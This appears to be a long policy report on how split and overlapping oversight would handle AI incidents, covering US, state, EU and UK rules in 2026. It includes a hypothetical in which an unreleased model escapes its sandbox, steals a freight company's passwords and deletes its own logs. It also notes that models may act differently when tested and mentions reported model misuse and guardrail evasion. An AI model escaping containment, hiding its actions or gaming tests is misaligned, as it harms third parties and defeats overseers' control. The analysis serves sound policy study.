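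The study had no random assignment and no comparison group. Every hospital got the programme, so anything else that made the wards safer during those months would also have looked like an effect of the programme. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started, although the two doctors who classified each incident did not. The doctors agreed only about 70% of the time before they discussed their differences.

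The results also varied in ways that better communication alone doesn't explain. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, an increase that could have been chance. Medication errors, about half of the total, barely changed. Starmer and colleagues introduced the checklist together with a workshop, role play, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, and they could not tell which parts had mattered.

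Later work shows that other hospitals can adopt I-PASS. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022) reports a follow-up at 32 hospitals, where the share of spoken handoffs containing all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. Receivers gave a good synthesis in 83% of spoken handoffs, up from 31%. Reported harm related to handoffs fell by nearly half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). This is weaker evidence than the 2014 result because the trainee doctors reported the events themselves after learning a method meant to prevent them.

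Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Six children's intensive care units in Argentina adopted a Spanish version of I-PASS in random order between July 2018 and May 2019. Their handoffs became much more complete, but the rate of preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. Eight intensive care units at two American teaching hospitals also introduced a structured handoff programme in random order. Clinicians there felt badly prepared for a shift less often, but their patients did not leave intensive care or come off ventilators any sooner.

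The Argentine trial leaves open whether better handoffs reduce preventable harm. Its margin of error runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, and some units used the programme for only four months. Intensive care staff also watch patients so closely that they may quickly notice when a colleague has left something out. An omission could last much longer on a general ward, or in an AI company where nobody looks at the model again until a release review. Still, the evidence that the programme reduced harm is much weaker than the evidence that it improved handoffs, and a regulator that saw only the completed forms would have judged the programme a clear success.

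### Bank supervisors who take turns

In the laboratory, both inspectors had the same instructions and little reason to disagree about what counted as a target. Regulators have more discretion. State-chartered American banks answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For many of these banks, the two supervisors alternate examinations on a fixed schedule.

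Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues used this rotation as a natural experiment in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Supervisors rate each bank's soundness under common rules. Neither the bank nor its supervisors choose whose turn it is, so a consistent difference between state and federal ratings of the same bank probably comes from the supervisors.

Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then partly undid this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse assets and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of later jobs at the banks. They attributed the difference mainly to how much weight each side gave the local economy, and partly to resources.

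More banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that leniency did harm. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because states differ in many ways besides their supervisors.

Supporters of overlap can point out that the rotation regularly brought in a stricter examiner than state supervision alone would have. But it also regularly gave the bank a more lenient examiner than federal supervision alone would have, one who could reverse an unwelcome rating, and critics can cite that. Every bank in the comparison had both supervisors, so the study can't show whether banks would have been safer with only one. Rotation also differs from having two supervisors at once, as Washington Mutual did before it collapsed in 2008, because under rotation it is always clear whose turn it is to examine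 the bank.

The findings challenge the assumption in the redundancy calculations that a second overseer only adds detections. A second overseer with the power to relax the first one's decision can also remove them. For AI, a strict evaluator's objection should therefore stand until someone has answered it, even if the next evaluator's report is more favourable.

### How common fragmentation is, and what it costs

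Farhang and Yaver (2016) measured how American laws from 1947 to 2008 divided responsibility for carrying them out. The average law gave powers to almost three executive agencies and contained about two and a half clauses that gave more than one body authority over the same regulatory activity. Division was more common when one party held the presidency and another controlled Congress, which fits Freeman and Rossi's view that legislators often have political reasons to divide authority. American lawmaking thus ordinarily produces shared authority, and a new AI law would probably do the same.

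The count covers what the laws provide and leaves out how agencies use their powers. Saito (2020) found that agencies started most joint policymaking themselves, without any requirement from Congress or the president. Many of the official instructions to coordinate are weak. President Obama's 2011 order on regulation, for example, told agencies to "attempt to promote" coordination, which left the decision to them. Even so, American agencies issued almost 3,000 joint rules between 1997 and 2016, or about 150 a year.

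Agencies also have political reasons to cooperate. By issuing a joint rule, they can signal to the president that a policy is sound, because they would be less likely to make the effort to agree on a bad one. A president who dislikes the rule then has to punish several agencies instead of one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the public health and disaster agencies jointly recommended reopening the economy more slowly than President Trump wanted, and his eventual plan moved towards their recommendation.

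This explanation suggests that voluntary cooperation will be rarest between agencies with very different aims, because they find it harder to agree. Those agencies are also the most likely to give a company conflicting instructions. The number of joint rules is poor evidence that agencies pass on warnings, since two agencies can negotiate a rule and still fail to tell each other about an accident.

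*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) examines how shared oversight affects companies. It uses the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, to measure how widely agencies shared responsibility for each subject. Companies facing more fragmented regulation had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new companies from entering an industry and made small ones more likely to leave. The harm came more from inconsistency between agencies than from duplication.

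That last finding affects how to reduce the burden. Requiring the agencies to use the same definitions, forms and deadlines can reduce inconsistency while each keeps its power to act. If duplication caused most of the burden, the obvious remedy would be to remove an agency, which would also remove a safety net.

The overlap may still have been worthwhile even though it raised companies' costs. A second fire inspection costs a restaurant extra, but the expense is justified if the second inspector finds enough blocked exits. Profits and productivity do not measure that benefit. Among the statistics on regulators described here, bank failures come closest to a safety outcome, and they suggest that the strictness of overseers matters more than their number.

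### From wards, factories and banks to AI

In both the laboratory experiments and the hospital trials, the amount of work people did was a poor measure of how much protection it gave. The students who followed the robot searched as long as the others but found fewer of its misses. The Argentine doctors filled in far more of the handoff form, but their patients suffered as much harm as before. An AI company can likewise report how many tests it ran or how many hours its evaluators spent, but neither number measures how many dangerous faults that work would catch.

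Airports measure detection directly by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners see, which also keeps screeners used to finding something. An AI company could similarly insert records of known misbehaviour into the logs that its staff review, and tell each reviewer their own results. This would test detection and create the expectation of feedback that prevented loafing in the control-room experiments. The planted cases would have to resemble real ones closely, or reviewers would learn to recognise them.

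The need for such practice may be greater in AI than in the experiments. People are worse at finding things they rarely see. Cymek put targets in one image out of ten, while screening finds only three to five cancers per 1,000 examinations, and serious misbehaviour by an AI model may be rarer still in the logs of everyday use. The control-room sessions also lasted less than an hour, and people with partners were already checking less by the end. But professional evaluators may loaf less, because they have reputations to protect and more interest in the result than a student earning €15.

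Blinding is also practical for AI if it restricts the evaluator's access to the developer's results but not to the model or background information. An outside evaluator who knows nothing about a model's safeguards or training may spend weeks learning what the developer could have explained in an hour. The developer can explain these things but withhold its own conclusions until the evaluator has recorded some. The drawback is that both may find the same fault. Cymek's experiments showed no clear difference between blinded and nonblinded pairs, so the evidence for blinding comes mainly from the chemical-checking experiments, in which people saw a nearly perfect partner's work and had other things to do. A busy evaluator reading a well-regarded laboratory's safety report is in much the same position.

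The I-PASS checklist would be harder to apply to AI oversight. A shift change has a fixed time, and both doctors know who is taking over. An engineer who sees an AI model reach a forbidden website may not know who needs to hear about it, and has no set time for reporting it. A company would have to name the receiver before it could borrow the rule that the receiver must repeat the message back.

Rotation, as used in bank examinations, offers a way to measure evaluators. If several evaluators took turns testing successive versions of a model, on a schedule the developer did not control, regular differences in their verdicts would show which were strict and which were lenient. Separating differences between evaluators from changes in the model would take many turns, and AI versions change far more between tests than most banks do between examinations.

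The targets in these studies, such as tumours and cracked capacitors, don't change when someone inspects them, but an AI model that recognises tests may behave differently during them. The gains that pairs achieved in the laboratory therefore probably overstate what a second evaluator adds, unless that evaluator examines the model's ordinary use instead of running more tests.

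## How authority is divided in the United States

Congress has debated AI regulation but passed no general law on it, so no federal agency has a statutory duty to oversee frontier models. Federal oversight rests on presidential orders, voluntary agreements with developers, and older powers, such as export control, that Congress created for other purposes. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order but generally can't use one to impose new duties on private companies unless a statute allows it. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws. The companies' clearest legal duties therefore come from the states, while the federal government has the specialist testers and the strongest means of pressure.

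### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave three bodies 60 days to design a voluntary programme for reviewing models before release: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. They had to consult the Commerce Department, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The order did not make any of the three the *lead agency*, the one named to coordinate others that keep their own powers.

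After consulting the others, the NSA's director alone determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". But the label has little force, because developers' cooperation is voluntary. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and they may help the government choose those partners. According to Tech Policy Press, an earlier draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. Both versions ruled out a mandatory licence.

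The programme is also narrower than its name suggests. The NSA decides whether a model qualifies based on classified tests of its "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that is poor at hacking but good at explaining how to make a biological virus more dangerous would not qualify, so the order assigns nobody to test it. The 30-day period is counted back from a model's release, so it never starts for a model that the company keeps for its own use. The company may still ask whether a model under development is covered.

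The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

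The tests should stay secret because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass them. The reason for also keeping secret the list of participants and the kinds of model that qualify is less clear. Gold found that some people inside AI companies were unsure which models the government would review. If a developer wrongly assumes that the NSA is checking for a danger, nobody outside the programme can spot the mistake.

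The order also gave the Treasury a different job, running a clearinghouse for software flaws that companies can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks them and helps distribute repairs. It could help limit the damage a model does by hacking, but it handles flaws in the software under attack rather than in the model.

### The testing office that the order does not mention

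The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Commerce has a consulting role through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. Yet CAISI was the part of the government that had signed testing agreements. On 5 May it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to do.

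A few days later CAISI deleted the announcement. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for this because the announcement would conflict with the order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies. The exclusion from meetings probably harmed oversight more than the deletion did, because it kept the people who had tested the models out of the discussions in which other agencies were deciding how to test them. Some contact remained because the NSA already worked with CAISI.

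CAISI is small for the work it has agreed to do. Gold put its annual funding at less than $15 million and its staff at roughly 30. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the funding at $10 million a year. Even if the entire staff tested models, each of the five companies would have about six testers for its several models.

Its leadership has also been unstable. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has filled in since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report from The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. According to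 ABC News, by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows from an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

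Critics of the informal arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. A tester who finds a dangerous capability also now has two chains of command, a formal one that ends with the commerce secretary and an informal one that ends in the White House. If the secretary and the White House disagree about whether to warn other agencies, it is unclear whose instruction the tester should follow.

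Government Executive (2026) reported that morale had fallen steeply at Cairncross's office, the White House office that gained influence. People there attributed the fall partly to misgivings in government and industry about the office's handling of AI and hacking. CISA, meanwhile, had lost many staff. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites an industry source who said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to give information about threats. That uncertainty alone can keep a company from passing on a warning it wants to share.

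### Two departments act against one company

Commerce's power to control exports is much stronger than its testing role. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the export-control directive against Anthropic to 12 June. The directive barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using the Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic then had to withdraw both. The government was worried that users could get around the models' guardrails, the built-in limits on what the models will do. Gold reported that around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners.

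Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and without basis in technical facts. OpenAI called the approach unsustainable. The disputes ended with both companies releasing their models widely.

If CSIS has the date right, Commerce imposed the export ban ten days after the president signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, though Gold's account puts the ban before the order. The ban and the order are legally compatible because the order's promise about licensing covers only what the order itself creates, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. A developer could still join the voluntary programme, tell the NSA about a weakness in its guardrails, and then have another department use that weakness as grounds to take the model off the market. This may be the right outcome if the weakness is serious, but it gives developers a reason to disclose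 less.

Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. He did so after the company refused to remove guardrails that stopped the armed forces from using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic kept working closely with the White House while it fought the designation in court, and Trump told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat to national security. In August a federal court ruled that the designation must be lifted, though a related case was still pending.

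Within a few months, one department punished Anthropic for keeping its guardrails and another acted because the company's guardrails were too easy to get around. Anthropic could have met both demands by dropping its limits on military use and strengthening those on hacking, but nobody below the president had the authority to decide which concern came first. A company in that position may reasonably conclude that satisfying one part of the government offers little protection from the rest.

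### Who receives incident reports

The federal position changed again in October, after Anthropic told the government that its models had misused government and other systems. The White House had just created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The group includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). On 9 October the force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional".

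Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties would follow. The force cites no statute, but it mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, part of the voluntary safety pact they joined in September. The demand is therefore best understood as strong political pressure. A company that depends on federal contracts and export permission might obey it as promptly as a law, but a court might not enforce it.

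Days later, the force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design the process for reporting incidents. The day after that, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices with their own channels for sharing information about incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, considers the two efforts different in scope, because the force wants reports of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks in general, while the three agencies concentrate on models that cross boundaries by themselves. The scopes do differ, but both include a model that leaves its test environment and breaks into a company, so the developer would have two federal channels for reporting the same incident.

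By December, the main federal roles were roughly as follows.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered"; helps design the tests |
| Treasury | Helps design the tests; runs the clearinghouse for software flaws |
| CISA | Helps design the tests; protects civilian government networks; receives voluntary incident reports |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the tests; shares informal control of CAISI |
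| Commerce | Houses NIST and CAISI; controls exports |
| Pentagon leadership | Judges AI suppliers for the military; designs the new reporting process |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demands incident reports from all AI companies |

Administration officials defend this division, telling Gold that involving several agencies is the right approach for a technology that touches so many industries. Supporters add that a fixed regulatory system could soon be out of date. The first point has merit because the Treasury understands banks and the NSA understands foreign hackers, and a single AI agency would need years to learn what both already know. Freeman and Rossi made a similar case for agencies with related tasks.

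But the disputes of 2026 were mostly about who tests models, who may talk to the companies, and who receives their reports, rather than about banks or foreign hackers. These tasks are much the same whatever industry uses a model, and one agency could lead on them while the others kept their powers. Much of the industry thought CAISI should lead. Some officials preferred the NSA, while others objected that its secrecy rules would complicate the work. The administration's defence is a reason for many agencies to have a say, but it does not explain why nobody has settled which one a developer should contact.

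### The state laws

States considered more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Most do not concern frontier models. In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage such laws with an order that threatened states' federal funding. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order did not stop the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A draft bill in Congress would now turn those laws into a federal regime.

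California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It targets "catastrophic risk", which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. New York based its law on California's but chose a different office and a shorter deadline.

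| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To which office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
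| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who may see it | Not open to public records requests; the state may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government | The state's AI office; reports are confidential |

California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services. The deadlines also start only when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that rarely examines its logs can report an incident months after it happened and still comply with the law.

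Fortune (2026) reported that Illinois legislation goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent auditor to review whether a developer follows its own policies. CSIS found that earlier versions of the California and New York bills included third-party evaluation, but legislators removed it. The final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used it. New York also lacks the whistleblower protection that CSIS found in most of the frameworks it compared.

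An Illinois auditor compares what a company does with what it promised. If the promise was weak, a company can pass the audit with a dangerous model. The audit is still useful because it can find breaches the company has not noticed, whereas every incident-reporting rule relies on the company to notice them.

None of the three laws lets an official order a developer to shut down a model. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but the governor vetoed it, and CSIS found that the newer bills all left the requirement out. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

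California's statute regulates some risks from models that developers never release. OpenAI's own framework covers such models only "in some cases". The statute requires large developers to have a plan for catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But developers write the plans, assessments and summaries themselves, and the public doesn't see the assessments or the summaries.

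### One incident in an unreleased model

Suppose a company in San Francisco with $2 billion in annual revenue is training a model it has no plans to release. During a hacking exercise, the model escapes from its sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. It enters the servers of a freight company in Ohio, copies some passwords and deletes part of its own activity log. The damage comes to $200,000, and nobody is hurt. The developer's staff discover all this on Monday 7 December 2026.

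This resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face, which also involved an unreleased model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for a test.

| Regime | Does it apply? | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| June order | No duty, since no release is planned | The NSA, if the company asks for an assessment |
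| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, as a demand without a stated penalty | The force, "immediately" |
| Federal incident practices | Yes, but voluntary | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Treasury clearinghouse | For the software flaw only, and voluntary | The Treasury and its partners |
| California | Perhaps | Office of Emergency Services, by 22 December |
| New York | Not yet; perhaps from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
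| Illinois | Indirectly | An independent auditor, at the next review under the law |

The California entry is uncertain because the statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which it did not here. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the $200,000 of harm here is far below the threshold. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if someone is hurt. The remaining category is deception. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can trigger a report if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

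Deleting the log was probably deceptive, and the exercise was designed to test hacking rather than deception. The developer is the first to judge whether the deletion shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. One company might reason that a model able to hide a break-in could hide something far worse, while another might call it a minor incident with a badly configured sandbox. If the second company is wrong, it has broken the law, but the state may never learn enough to establish that. An employee who works on such risks and disagrees could report the concern to California's attorney general, and the statute would protect them from retaliation if the concern was reasonable.

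The federal practices have a wider definition. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is harmed. The practices also cover near-misses, so the company could report an escape that its staff stopped at the last moment. But an action does not count if its main cause was an outsider who manipulated the model, for instance by planting instructions on a web page. The staff may not know at first whether that happened, so they may have to investigate before they can tell which kind of report to write.

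Federal reporting has the most duplication. The developer might send much the same account to the force, NIST, the NSA and CISA within a few days, and to California two weeks later. The definitions and deadlines all differ, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that inconsistency between agencies harms companies more than duplication does. One shared form would save work, and every recipient would still get the report.

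The number of recipients also makes oversight look more reliable than it is, because all of them learn of the incident from the developer. If the developer's staff miss the break-in or decide it was harmless, every recipient misses it too, which is a common-cause failure. Apart from the developer, only the freight company has its own evidence, and it may see only an unexplained login.

The freight company also has the weakest claim to be told. Neither the June order nor California's incident rule requires the developer to warn it. The Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved", and it expects companies to work with those they affect, but it set no specific deadline. Meanwhile, the stolen passwords still work. If they open customers' accounts, state data breach laws may require the freight company to notify those customers,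 but it can't do so until it learns of the theft.

No one outside the developer has clear authority to make decisions about the model. The NSA can classify it, the auditor can criticise the company, and California can seek a penalty for a missing report. Commerce could restrict foreigners' access, perhaps including that of foreign employees, but American staff could still run the model. If the company decided to resume the exercise the day after sending officials its reports, they would have to persuade it to wait or look for grounds to go to court.

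Small changes to the facts would change which oversight applies. If the break-in had disabled a hospital's computers and injured a patient, California's rule on loss of control would clearly apply. If the model had instead shown a colleague how to make a pathogen more infectious, without deceiving anyone or causing harm, there might be no reportable incident in California, and the NSA's cyber tests would not measure that capability. If the model were put on the market, California would require a public report on it at release, but the state's definition of a critical safety incident would stay the same.

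## How authority is divided in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, distinguishes *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, from the *AI systems* that companies build on them, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the models, including frontier models. Market surveillance authorities, the national agencies that check whether products on sale are lawful, supervise most of the systems. The United Kingdom has no comparable law, and its existing regulators apply their own statutes to AI.

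### Models and the systems built on them

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how authority is divided between the two levels. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the amended text, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model. It also supervises any AI system that forms all or part of a "very large" online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. These powers began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

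National authorities oversee some AI systems even when one company built both the system and its underlying model. These include products with their own EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities supervise these systems instead of the AI Office.

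| What needs supervision | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | AI Office |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own model | AI Office |
| A Danish company's hiring tool, built on OpenAI's model | Danish authority |
| A Danish employer's use of ChatGPT to rank applicants | Danish authority |
| A medical device that OpenAI builds on its own model | National authority |

The division of authority between the AI Office and national authorities is unclear in one respect. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA. The rule on systems and models from one company has exceptions, but the rule on large platforms has none. If OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that counted as a medical device, the first rule would leave the feature to a national authority and the second would give it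 to the AI Office.

### How the two levels work together

Suppose the Danish hiring tool rejects older applicants, and the Danish authority suspects that OpenAI's model is at fault. The authority has no power over the model, but if it can't finish its investigation without information about the model, the AI Act lets it ask the AI Office, which can enforce access. The office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. When a high-risk system poses a serious risk in several countries, their authorities can also investigate jointly, with the AI Office helping to coordinate.

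The route is slower if the Danish authority suspects that ChatGPT itself breaks the law. Through Denmark's single point of contact, it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request that sets out the facts and the rules at issue. The office must take "utmost account" of the request, but may decline to act if it gives reasons. It has up to four months to announce its decision, and a developer could easily replace the model behind the product in that time.

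The AI Office must also notify the national authority in a company's home country before an inspection, and the authority in any country where it plans to restrict a system or withdraw it from the market. It can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, impose fines, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income. Its officials can enter and seal business premises in the EU, but not premises elsewhere, such as a laboratory in San Francisco.

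In Camacho and Glicksman's terms, the EU has chosen distinct rather than overlapping authority. The European Parliament and Council wanted to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". As a result, national authorities that notice a fault in ChatGPT that the AI Office has missed can't themselves use the AI Act to take the product off the market. They improve detection only to the extent that the AI Office acts on their requests.

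Limits on using information also apply inside the Commission, which enforces both the AI Act and the DSA's special duties for large platforms. The AI Office may use information from its investigations of AI systems only for AI Act purposes. The amending law's preamble adds that officials may use information collected under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If one Commission team had evidence that a chatbot produces illegal images, another team would therefore need the company's permission to use it. The rule prevents evidence that companies hand over for one purpose from being used to penalize them for another, but it also makes it harder to combine what the two teams know.

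National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from the AI Act supervisor whenever they need them to do their job.

### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident". Developers of models with "systemic risk" must tell the AI Office "without undue delay". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, normally have up to 15 days to report, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. This second duty will probably have little effect for now, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

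Both duties depend on one definition. An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the definition, and property damage can fall far below California's $1 billion threshold, but one of these harms has to happen. If an agent escapes from its sandbox and staff stop it before it does any damage, the definition probably doesn't cover the escape, whereas the voluntary American practices include reporting such near-misses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly closes this gap, because developers that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including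 cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

The Digital Omnibus also changed who is told about incidents involving high-risk AI systems. When the AI Office supervises a system, the provider reports incidents to the office, which must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Suppose an American developer has its representative in Ireland and its system injures someone in Poland. The new provision requires the office to tell the Irish authority but does not mention the Polish one. General duties to cooperate may lead the office to tell Poland anyway, but it has no deadline for doing so.

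### Models that a company keeps for itself

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, shows that the Act applies to developers "placing on the market" a general-purpose model in the EU and excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An experimental model that a company never releases is therefore probably outside the reporting duty, even if it breaks into someone else's servers. The internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face could have been outside the duty for this reason.

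The Act might still apply to an unreleased model in two ways. First, developers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that arise during development as well as use, so a company that later releases a model may have to account for what happened in training. Second, the Act's preamble exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that relies on an unreleased model to run its public chatbot might therefore have to treat that model as being on the market. The argument is plausible, but a developer deciding whether to report an incident could reasonably conclude the opposite.

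### Reports under other laws

Suppose the unreleased model in the Ohio example had instead broken into a shipping company in Antwerp and copied its employees' passwords. Three other EU laws might require someone to report the break-in: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the NIS2 cybersecurity directive and the DSA. The table compares that incident with a real one from early 2026, in which users of the social network X had its AI chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised images of real people.

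| Law | Who reports, to whom and how fast | Antwerp break-in | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duty for models | Developer to the AI Office, without undue delay | Probably not, since the model is unreleased | Perhaps, as a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data to a data protection authority, within 72 hours of learning of a breach | Shipping company, unless the risk to employees is unlikely | Probably not, since nobody breached security |
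| NIS2 | Important companies to a national cybersecurity body, with a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | Shipping company, if the disruption or loss is severe | No |
| DSA | Hosting service to the police, promptly, if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | No | X, in cases involving such a crime |

In the Antwerp case, the clearest reporting duties fall on the shipping company, which knows the least about the cause. It would report stolen passwords to the data protection authority and an intruder to the cybersecurity body. Neither report would have to mention AI, because the company may not know that a model was responsible. The developer does know, but it probably has no duty to tell the company or either public body.

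### Four regulators and one chatbot

The AI company xAI makes Grok, which X had built into its platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that the images Grok produced included at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Regulators opened four main investigations within about five weeks.

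| Date in 2026 | Regulator | Company under investigation | Law and main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | X | Online Safety Act: did X limit the spread of the images and remove them quickly? |
| 26 January | European Commission | X | DSA: did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator | X's Irish company and xAI | UK data protection law: did they use personal data lawfully and with safeguards? |
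| 17 February | Data Protection Commission, Ireland | X's Irish company | GDPR: did it have a lawful basis, protective design and an impact assessment? |

France also had criminal proceedings under way, according to GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm*. In their announcements, the regulators credit outside reports with alerting them. The Irish regulator says its contact with X began with the first media stories (Data Protection Commission, 2026), and the UK regulator refers to reports that people had used Grok to make such images (ICO, 2026). Incident-reporting duties seem to have played little part.

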